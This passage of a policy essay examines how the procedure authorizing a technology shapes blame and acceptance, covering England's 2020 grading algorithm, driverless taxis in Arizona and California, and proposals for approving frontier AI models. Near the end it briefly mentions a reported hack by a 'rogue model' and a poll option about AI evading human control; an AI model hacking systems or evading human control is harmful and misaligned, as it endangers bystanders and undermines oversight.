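Delegating cut the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds, even though the second player had the same selfish reason to choose the unfair split. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. In a ten-round version, the punishers didn't become more suspicious of delegators as they gained experience.

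Unlike the second player in the experiment, Ofqual did not have a free choice. Its report describes lower grades as inevitable, given teachers' generous grading and the minister's direction. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest dividing responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad result. Suppose mass downgrading had a 10% chance before the direction, an 80% chance after it, and became certain when Ofqual chose its model. Williamson would then be responsible for 70 points of the 90-point increase and Ofqual for 20.

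People don't always divide blame so carefully. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, a later experiment, found that people can escape blame by delegating even to intermediaries who have no power over the result. After the reversal, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on August 25. The next day Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job. Williamson stayed in office for another year.

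This fits the prediction that the procedure shifts the blame, and the case offers more evidence on that prediction than on the other three. But the people who lost their jobs were not necessarily the ones the public blamed. Prime ministers decide which ministers keep their jobs, and many newspapers and opposition politicians had called for Williamson to go. In defence of Ofqual, its chair, Roger Taylor, told the Education Committee in September that the regulator had first advised holding socially distanced exams or delaying them.

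Johnson's phrase suggests that officials may also be able to shift blame to software. In another version of the experiment, the first player could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. The first player lost 2.98 points after an unfair result, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some of the blame, but much less than delegating to a person did. The grading algorithm may have shifted even less blame from its owners, because they had designed it to lower grades, whereas a die has no purpose.

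### Was the procedure at fault?

One could reply that the procedure looked respectable but was flawed in important ways, and that people were right to be angry about it. Williamson's first direction limited appeals to whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly, so a pupil could not argue that she deserved a better grade than the model had given her. Cuthbert told dissatisfied pupils that they could probably do nothing except take an exam in the autumn, which would probably mean waiting a year to start university.

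On August 6 Ofqual allowed schools to appeal if they could show that earlier pupils were a poor guide to that year's. The second direction let them appeal if a pupil had done better in a mock exam, which Williamson called part of a "triple lock". Not every pupil had taken a valid mock, and only the school could appeal. Ofqual published the rules for mock appeals on August 15 and withdrew them the same evening. So for the four days the grades stood, most pupils had no working way to contest them.

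Officials had also received warnings. A letter published by Schools Week (2021) contained the objection that pupils would be judged "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The Education Committee's *Getting the grades they’ve earned* (2020) called for Ofqual to publish its model early for others to examine. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, repeated its concerns about fairness and transparency the day before the results. In *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*, he warned of a huge social injustice. Ofqual published the full method on results day (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The formal reply to the committee came on September 24, five weeks after the reversal.

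Leventhal thought that people look for a voice in a procedure and a way to correct its mistakes, among other things. The consultation gave people some voice, but there was hardly any way to correct mistakes. In the experiments on permits and company algorithms, people also valued the right to appeal. Appeals may matter more than consultation beforehand, because people know what they want to contest once a decision has been made.

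Still, most of the warnings were about the model's effects on pupils. Acting on them would have meant changing the model, as Ireland did. A better appeals process would have left the 281,000 grade cuts in place until someone had heard each case. By results day, the minister had also promised appeals based on mock exams, but this did little to calm people.

In February 2021, Williamson again directed Ofqual after another consultation, and this time teachers set the grades, according to the Department for Education's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021). The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 45%, and there were no comparable protests. The minister and the type of procedure were the same as in 2020, which suggests that people had mainly objected to the lower grades. But pupils in 2021 could also see the evidence behind their grades and appeal against them, so it is hard to tell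 whether the higher grades or these safeguards explain the lack of protests.

The generous grades also disadvantaged some people, such as pupils from other years who would compete with the class of 2020 for places and jobs. These pupils did not learn of their loss on a results day, and few protested.

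## Driverless taxis in Arizona and California

The neighboring states of Arizona and California authorized driverless cars through different procedures. Arizona's governor allowed them on public roads by executive order. In California, two state agencies issue permits, sometimes over the objections of the cities where the cars drive. Neither state has held a direct vote on the cars, although some Californians want one. Uber, Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) and Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, all operated in both states at some point.

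### Arizona: permission by order

Doug Ducey, Arizona's governor, signed the first order in August 2015. It required state agencies to do whatever was necessary to support self-driving cars on public roads, and created an oversight committee and pilot programs at universities. Companies that kept a person at the wheel did not need a special permit or have to report how their cars performed.

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. California revoked the registration of 16 cars, and Uber took them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads".

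Ducey's second order, on March 1, 2018, covered cars with nobody inside. Companies had to state in writing that their cars met federal and state law, could obey traffic rules, and would come to a safe stop if the software failed. They also had to accept responsibility for traffic tickets. The state did not test the cars, and cities had no say in the decision. By then Waymo had already begun a driverless test program in Phoenix, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). In 2021 the legislature backed the governor's approach by writing similar rules into law.

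### California: two agencies and two permits

California's legislature put the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of self-driving cars in 2012. Waymo tested with safety drivers from 2014 and in October 2018 got the state's first permit to test without them, for about three dozen cars (Route Fifty, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). Companies still have to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to operate commercially. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, an ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

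A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the two agencies divide the work. The DMV decides whether and where the cars can drive on public roads, and issues a permit if it is satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The commission reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as responding to a hostile person near the car or helping a blind passenger find the right vehicle.

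The commissioners decide a company's first application. The commission's staff decide most later changes, and they check only whether a change fits what the commissioners have already allowed. This table shows how that worked for Waymo.

| Waymo applied | Approved | Who approved it | Main areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | August 2023 | Commissioners | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
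| January 2024 | March 2024 | Staff | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| March 2025 | May 2025 | Staff | More of the Peninsula, including San José |
| January 2026 | August 2026 | Staff | More of northern and southern California |

San Francisco's officials opposed the 2023 approval, partly because driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews. The commissioners approved both Waymo and Cruise by three votes to one. One of the three who voted yes, John Reynolds, had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021 (Mission Local, 2025). An expert agency whose members come from the industry can lose the appearance of impartiality, which is its main advantage over a governor.

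### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, seventeen days after Ducey's second order, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

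Uber stopped its tests in every city the next day. On March 26 Ducey suspended the company's permission to test in Arizona and called the crash an "unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. He did not withdraw his orders. Waymo kept driving around Phoenix and opened a paid taxi service there in December.

One death is only weak evidence about how safe a car is, but it is some evidence. Uber's cars had driven about three million miles by then, and American drivers were killing about 1.16 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over three million miles was about 0.035, and the chance of at least one was about 3.4%. People who concluded that Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers were therefore learning from the outcome, though a careful statistician would have wanted more data.

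Investigators named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber's safety management and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. As in England, the person who authorized the system kept his job. Ducey won reelection by 14 points eight months after the crash, although voters had many reasons for their choice besides his policy on cars.

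Folger's theory predicts that the lack of an agency review in Arizona should have added little to people's resentment if California's procedure would not have prevented the death. Uber had obtained a California testing permit in March 2017 and still held it at the time of the crash, so a California agency had also approved the company's tests. But California required companies to report how often a person had to take over from the software. The New York Times reported after the crash that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo averaged about 5,600 in California. Similar reports in Arizona might have led officials to act sooner.

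### The Cruise collision

The worst case in California happened seven weeks after the commissioners' vote. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet at about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the commission suspended its permission to carry passengers. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the DMV's claim that the company had not shown officials the footage of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis that December.

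Waymo kept its permits, and in January 2024 the DMV let it expand. Officials in both states punished the company involved and let its competitor continue, much as Americans lost confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine but not in Pfizer's. California's agencies took 22 days to act, while Arizona's governor took eight. However, the governor was responding to a death that Uber had acknowledged, whereas the DMV had to establish what Cruise had told it.

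### A cat's death and the language of consent

Late on October 27, 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District killed KitKat, a cat that had lived at a local market for six years. Waymo said he had darted under the car as it drove away. Two witnesses told Mission Local that he had first stood in front of the car for about seven seconds.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a person could have seen the cat go underneath and checked before driving off. The cars have no sensors under them, and in her view the software doesn't understand that something out of sight is still there. She thought Waymo should have learned this from the Cruise collision.

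On November 4 Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors (the county's legislature), announced a resolution calling on the state to let voters decide whether driverless cars could operate in their counties. About 70 people attended the announcement. Fielder was responding to something the car had done, but her complaint was about who had made the decision. She objected to corporations making choices that affected neighborhoods "without our consent".

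The complaint is slightly inaccurate, because the companies had permission from two state agencies under a law passed by elected representatives. But San Francisco's voters had never had a direct say, and the commissioners had overruled the city's officials. Someone could accept the state's legal right to decide and still feel that nobody had asked the neighborhood.

At least a dozen pedestrians had died on San Francisco's streets that year. In a popular comment under Mission Local's article, a reader asked whether residents would also get to vote on human-driven cars. The challenge is fair, but people chose to accept the risks of ordinary cars over generations, and most of them also drive, while many people who live where driverless taxis operate do not use them.

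On the day KitKat died, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told an audience that a self-driving car would inevitably kill someone and that society would accept it. Folger's example of the die suggests she could be right if people think they agreed to a small risk in advance, but Fielder argued that they had not agreed to anything.

### San Diego objects

The DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo on November 21, 2025. Waymo was then providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). In January 2026, Waymo asked the commission to approve its updated passenger safety plan. Approval would let it carry paying passengers in the new areas.

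The commission received 29 responses supporting the expansion, from groups that included chambers of commerce, cycling organizations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organizations for blind people. These responses don't measure what most Californians thought. The only two protests came from San Diego. The Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys, warned that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, and pointed to the disruption during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also said that the cars would hurt the taxi trade and that cities and counties should have a say. The transit system's taxicab committee asked the commission to reject the application, arguing that drivers would lose their jobs.

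In May the staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety during major disruptions. They approved the application on August 14 and ruled both protests outside the scope of the review. Under the commission's rules, a protest at this stage can't rely on objections to a policy the commission has already adopted. The staff said that competition with taxis and local control belonged in a separate process for writing new rules, and that the cars' safety on the road was a matter for the DMV.

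San Diego's transit system therefore had only a limited voice. The staff read its objections, but nothing it said about local control could have changed the result. The staff were following their legal limits rather than ignoring people. Even so, the transit system was in much the same position as the children in the sticker game whom the puppets consulted and then overruled.

On September 14 San Diego's city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars can operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Two council members spoke that day alongside transport workers and labor leaders, as City News Service's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026) had announced. The council asked for power for the city government, which could then decide without a referendum, whereas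 Fielder wanted voters to decide.

Ride-hail drivers and local officials brought the same demand to the commission in San Francisco on October 29. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the crowd chanted "Our streets! Our safety! Our say". The commission was already writing new rules for driverless cars, so the protesters raised their objections at a stage when they could affect those rules.

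### Freeways and trolley tracks

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. On November 11 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway.

The public learned of the ban on November 17. A DMV spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The DMV also cited similar incidents on May 18. Waymo did not deny the incidents, but said that nobody had been hurt, that no car had hit anything, and that it was working with officials to resume freeway operations.

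The problem had come up before. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It then resumed the service. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Leventhal thought people look for this sort of correction in a fair procedure, and the DMV could make it without withdrawing Waymo's permission to operate on ordinary streets.

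After the ban, Waymo also stopped driving on freeways elsewhere, including in Phoenix (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A California agency had effectively changed what happened on Arizona's roads, where it has no authority.

On the day the ban became public, a Waymo car stopped on the trolley tracks near a station in downtown San Diego. It reversed through the lowered barrier to get off the tracks while the warning lights were flashing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* lists the damaged barrier but no collision with a train. The entry relies on press reports and a widely shared video, with no statement from a regulator, so what happened is much better established than why.

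The transit system had warned the commission about blocked trolley tracks nine months earlier. The commission's staff had left road safety to the DMV, which had approved the area before the transit system filed its protest. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials again called for more local control after the incident. Under Folger's theory, the failure to act on the warning should cause particular resentment, because people in San Diego can easily imagine a procedure in which somebody had acted on it. But local control would have prevented the incident only if the city had kept the cars away from the crossing or found the fault that Waymo and the DMV had missed.

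### What the polls can tell us

The most useful polls come from the American Automobile Association, a drivers' organization that regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The question changed between the two events in this table, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Event | Afraid before | Afraid after |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Tempe, March 2018 | 63% (December 2017) | 73% (April 2018) |
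| Cruise collision, October 2023 | 68% (January 2023) | 66% (January 2024) |

Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point rise after the Tempe crash. A year later the figure was still 71%. But the figure had fallen from 78% to 63% during 2017 without any event as dramatic as the crash, so these answers can change a lot for other reasons.

Fear did not rise after the Cruise collision. This could be because the collision was not fatal, whereas Herzberg's was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Many people had also made up their minds by 2023. The polls used national samples in which most respondents lived in neither state, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a governor's order or an agency permit.

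In San Francisco, polls by GrowSF, a political group that supports moderate candidates, found that support for driverless taxis rose from 44% of the city's voters in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. The Cruise collision, Cruise's removal from the streets and a large increase in Waymo rides all happened between the two polls. Support rose even though the state had approved the cars over the city's objections. GrowSF's political aims are a reason for some caution about its polls, but it is hard to attribute a 23-point rise to them.

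No pollster seems to have asked people in both states the same question before and after any of these events. Comparable polls from just before and after KitKat's death, San Diego's resolution or the freeway ban don't seem to exist either. The protests and resolutions show what organized groups and politicians wanted, but they can't substitute for polls.

In the two years through the end of 2018, people in Chandler, Arizona, attacked Waymo's vans about two dozen times, sometimes slashing tires or throwing rocks. Opponents in California have more often complained to public bodies, perhaps because the state's permit process gives them applications to protest.

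According to Waymo's data, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These figures leave out incidents without a crash, such as a car blocking a fire engine or entering a closed work zone without hitting anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation, which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new problems for emergency services. Someone can therefore believe the crash figures and still want the city to have more control.

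### Why two states cannot settle the question

In Arizona, a governor gave permission for driverless cars, and the technology carried on after a death. In California, agencies gave permission, and cities are still fighting it. The difference in procedure may not explain the difference in reaction, because San Francisco is much denser than the Phoenix suburbs and has stronger unions. The events also differ in company, year and severity, with a death in 2018, a serious injury in 2023 and traffic violations in 2026.

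Companies' choice of where to operate would also complicate the comparison, even if the cities were identical. Uber went to Arizona after refusing to follow California's rules. A permissive procedure may attract less careful companies and so lead to worse accidents. If Arizonans had become angrier than Californians, they might have been reacting to worse behavior by the cars rather than judging the same behavior more harshly. The Tempe investigators' criticism of Arizona's oversight suggests that this is a real possibility.

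Waymo makes a better comparison possible because it now runs a similar service in both states. Researchers could survey residents of Phoenix and San Francisco regularly and wait for the next incident that affects Waymo everywhere, such as a recall. They would then compare how much opinion changed in each city. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between those changes, with about 65% of people in favor, they would need

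*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05² ≈ 2,850

people in each city, both before and after. That makes about 11,400 interviews. The freeway ban would have been a good occasion, because Waymo paused the service in Phoenix and San Francisco within days.

The two cities would still differ in other ways, and many residents probably don't know who authorized the cars. An experiment within Arizona would avoid the differences between cities. Since the governor's order and the 2021 law contain similar rules, researchers could truthfully tell one random group in Phoenix about the order and another about the law, then ask both to read about the freeway incidents and rate Waymo. This would compare authorization by a governor with authorization by a legislature, not by an agency or a referendum, but participants would be judging a real technology by its actual record.

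### Should counties vote?

The best argument for local votes is that the problems are local. When a car blocks a fire engine or a trolley, city services have to deal with it, but city officials currently mostly have to ask somebody else to act. After Waymo's cars added to the traffic on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state to ask what it could do (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Lurie also thanked Waymo for pausing its San Francisco service before the November storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

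The main objection is practical. Cummings told Mission Local that county-by-county bans would be a "bureaucratic nightmare", and none of the experts the newspaper contacted supported Fielder's idea. Waymo's service in the San Francisco area already crosses county lines. If San Mateo County voted no, the cars could not drive up the Peninsula between San Francisco and San José or take passengers to San Francisco's airport, which is in the county. Waymo similarly said in its reply to San Diego that the commission had already declined to give cities a veto because it would create a patchwork of rules.

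The objection is weaker against local control in general. San Diego's transit system already regulates the city's taxis, and cab companies operate under local rules. Cummings herself would let counties ask for exceptions, such as keeping the cars out of areas with many homeless encampments. The DMV's 2026 rules let local officials close areas to the cars during emergencies (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). In 2024 State Senator Dave Cortese proposed letting cities and counties issue their own permits, but he withdrew the bill after other legislators opposed it.

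A ballot could also let voters choose conditions, such as the hours or areas in which the taxis operate, instead of only voting yes or no, much as the Indonesian villagers chose among projects. Voters who wanted fewer cars and lost might accept a result that limited the cars to certain streets more easily than one that let them go everywhere.

The people who demand a vote may not care about the procedure itself. The Teamsters union, whose members drive for a living, stood beside Fielder. San Diego's taxicab committee asked the commission to deny the application outright. Three months before KitKat died, Fielder had co-sponsored a resolution, passed 11–0, supporting a statewide ban on driverless deliveries to homes and businesses (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Supporting California State Assembly Bill No. 33 (Aguiar-Curry)*, 2025). The bill would have set one rule for all of California,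 whatever any county's voters thought. Opponents of the cars may prefer whichever procedure seems most likely to restrict the cars, and the Swedish experiments found that people think a procedure is fairer when they get what they want.

Other evidence points the other way. San Diego's transit system objected before Waymo had carried paying passengers there, so it was not simply reacting to a bad result. If GrowSF's poll was right, San Francisco voters would probably have approved the cars in a referendum, so Fielder was asking for a vote she might well have lost.

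Researchers could test why opponents want a referendum by telling half of a sample of them that most voters in their county support the cars. If that half became less interested in a referendum than the rest, they had probably wanted a vote mainly as a way to win. Researchers could run the same test on Waymo supporters who dislike local votes by telling half of them that their county would vote yes. Waymo would benefit from the single state rule it prefers, but that doesn't make its point about county lines wrong.

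## Authorizing frontier AI models

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier AI model, whereas Waymo needs two permits to carry passengers in California. The company decides whether to release the model, under safety rules it writes itself. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to a vetted group of organizations that defend software, because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used programs.

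*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws leave the decision to release a model with the company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### Voluntary review at the White House

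The federal government began to influence releases on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license. The White House had first proposed 90 days and postponed the signing in May over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

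Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the whole public lost access. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

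The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A month later, it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has seen it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the large companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

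Two think tanks, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describe this as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order was always going to become an involuntary approval system. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. Both views can be right, because a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's model has good reason to agree to a request, whether or not the government could enforce it.

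This is an executive mandate, like Arizona's, but Governor Ducey let cars onto the roads without testing them, whereas the White House held back models that companies wanted to release. The Center for American Progress strongly criticizes the secrecy but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### What Congress might do instead

Members of Congress have proposed several statutes to replace this arrangement. The table describes four of them as they stood in early December 2026, when none was law. The first three descriptions are based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and the fourth on Reason's November 2026 article on Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal.

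| Proposal | Who would decide on a release | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A federal regulator, which must approve an advanced model first | Government evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it | The company, unless the regulator blocks a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The company, unless the regulator blocks a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to third parties |
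| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody could authorize superintelligent AI or systems with certain precursor traits | A pause in advanced AI development |

The original FRONTIER Act relied on audits, incident reports and documents describing a model, known as model cards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act appears to be the proposal outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Before he wrote the MONITOR Act, Schiff had called for a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate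 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The difference between approving a model and declining to block it could matter a lot after an accident. Under the MONITOR Act, a named official would have signed off on the model that caused the harm. Under the other two bills, the regulator would only have failed to stop it. The company would then probably bear more of the blame, even if the regulator had run the same tests.

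### Whom people say they trust

Three surveys cover who should control advanced AI, but none of them asks exactly the question that Congress faces.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was for the most capable AI systems to be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or more. Their second question is more informative, because it's hard to object to oversight by a responsible entity. They asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

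The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who picked something else chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option. Those respondents would probably be less willing to give a new regulator a chance than people with no opinion.

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to favor multinational partnerships. I used the regression coefficients in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* to compare someone who rated monitoring 10 with an otherwise similar person who rated it 5. Relative to choosing "none of the above," the first person's odds of choosing a multinational partnership were 2.8 times as high, their odds of choosing the U.S. government were 1.7 times as high, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 40% lower.

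However, managing and operating a model is different from deciding whether its developer may release it. "The U.S. Government" could also mean the president, Congress or an agency. A referendum was not one of the choices.

The seven-country experiment from December 2025 has the same gap, since it asked people to choose between governments and technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, while people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. They also asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". People who distrusted their government were about as likely to agree as people who trusted it, so support for regulation doesn't depend much on trust in whoever enforces it.

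The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to the current debate. It reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, with questions in which respondents had to choose between two approaches.

| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | 68% | Light touch | 20% |
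| Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful AI | 21% |
| Required government review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% |

The wording of at least one question favored the winning side. The option with mandatory standards was described as stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, while the option without regulation left users responsible for illegal activity. The sample also came from online panels that people sign up for. But support for oversight was between 59% and 78% in all eight of the institute's questions about it, so different wording would more likely change the size of the majority than reverse it.

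The poll ended on June 11, the day before the Commerce Department acted against Fable, so respondents chose required review before they had seen the government take away a popular product. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, which is a problem for the Senate draft.

Fathom's *AI Governance*, an American survey report, found that people trust independent experts and nonprofits more than technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials to ensure safeguards. In the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 59% of the 1,601 Californians surveyed did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data.

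### Why trust in advance is not acceptance after harm

Someone who would rather have an agency than a company authorize a model has only ranked the two. They can still be furious with the agency when a model it approved shuts down a hospital's computers. The survey answers don't measure how much harm people would forgive.

The earlier experiments also give reasons to expect a gap between how people judge a procedure and how they judge its results. Swedish students thought votes were much fairer than decisions made for them, but when real money was involved, they were hardly more willing to accept the results. In the surveys about Elián González, people's opinion of the procedure before the raid did not help predict their opinion afterward. Trust can also raise expectations, so if the public believes that drug-style review makes AI safe, the first serious failure could disappoint them more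 than it would under a looser system that promised less.

The evidence from the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause partly supports the opposite view. People who trusted the CDC were much more likely to see the pause as a sign that monitoring worked. But they were judging an agency they knew, one that had existed for decades. A new AI regulator would start without that record, and when the public was asked whom to trust, the most common answer was "none of the above".

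A better survey would ask people to react to a specific incident, as in the missing experiment on ambulance software. Even repeating the June questions after a real incident would help. In July 2026 lawmakers introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after what *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as hacking by a rogue model. The bill is evidence of how some politicians reacted, but not of whether voters became more or less confident in government review, which had been in place for only seven weeks.

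### What voters did about data centers and cameras

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that they favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected all 13 measures in favor of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Voters had also favored limits in six local votes earlier in the year.

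Nine of the 40 results were advisory, but many of the others had practical effects. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four proposals to rezone land for industrial use, which would have allowed data centers there.

The November results were worse for data centers than polling might have suggested. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% preferred banning local data centers to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but when the alternative was data centers with guardrails, 38% preferred a ban and 47% preferred the guardrails. Most of the November ballots didn't offer a guardrails option. A data center also brings noise and uses land, water and electricity near the people voting, while most of its benefits go elsewhere, much as in Barendrecht. So the results are better evidence of how people feel about living near AI infrastructure than of whether they would let a company release a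 model.

According to Reason's election report, voters in some places also rejected automated license plate readers, which are cameras with software that records the plates of passing cars. These voters were presumably objecting to what the software does, so their votes are a closer parallel to authorizing an AI system.

Campaign promises offered another route to authorization. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governor's race after promising to keep a moratorium on data center construction until the state passes a law on the centers' effects. Voters would, in a sense, have approved an executive mandate that kept this promise, but they were also choosing a governor on many other issues.

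A vote's effect on later judgments is hard to measure because the vote can also change which technologies go ahead. If voters mostly approve technologies they already like, people will judge those technologies more favorably afterward, even if voting changes nobody's attitude. Comparing opinions of these technologies with opinions of those released by companies would then wrongly suggest that voting improved people's attitudes. Where voters say no, as with the four sites in Wilmington, there is no later behavior to judge.

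### What to expect from each procedure

If a company releases a model on its own authority and the model works well, most people will probably judge it by using it and never ask who approved it. If the model causes harm, the company faces the anger alone. But users and bystanders may react differently. In the heart surgery experiment, people were less critical of a failed operation when the patient had made the decision himself. A person who chose to use a chatbot is in a similar position, while someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack made no such choice. The worst harms from frontier models would mostly fall on bystanders, so a company can't count on users' consent to protect it from blame for those harms.

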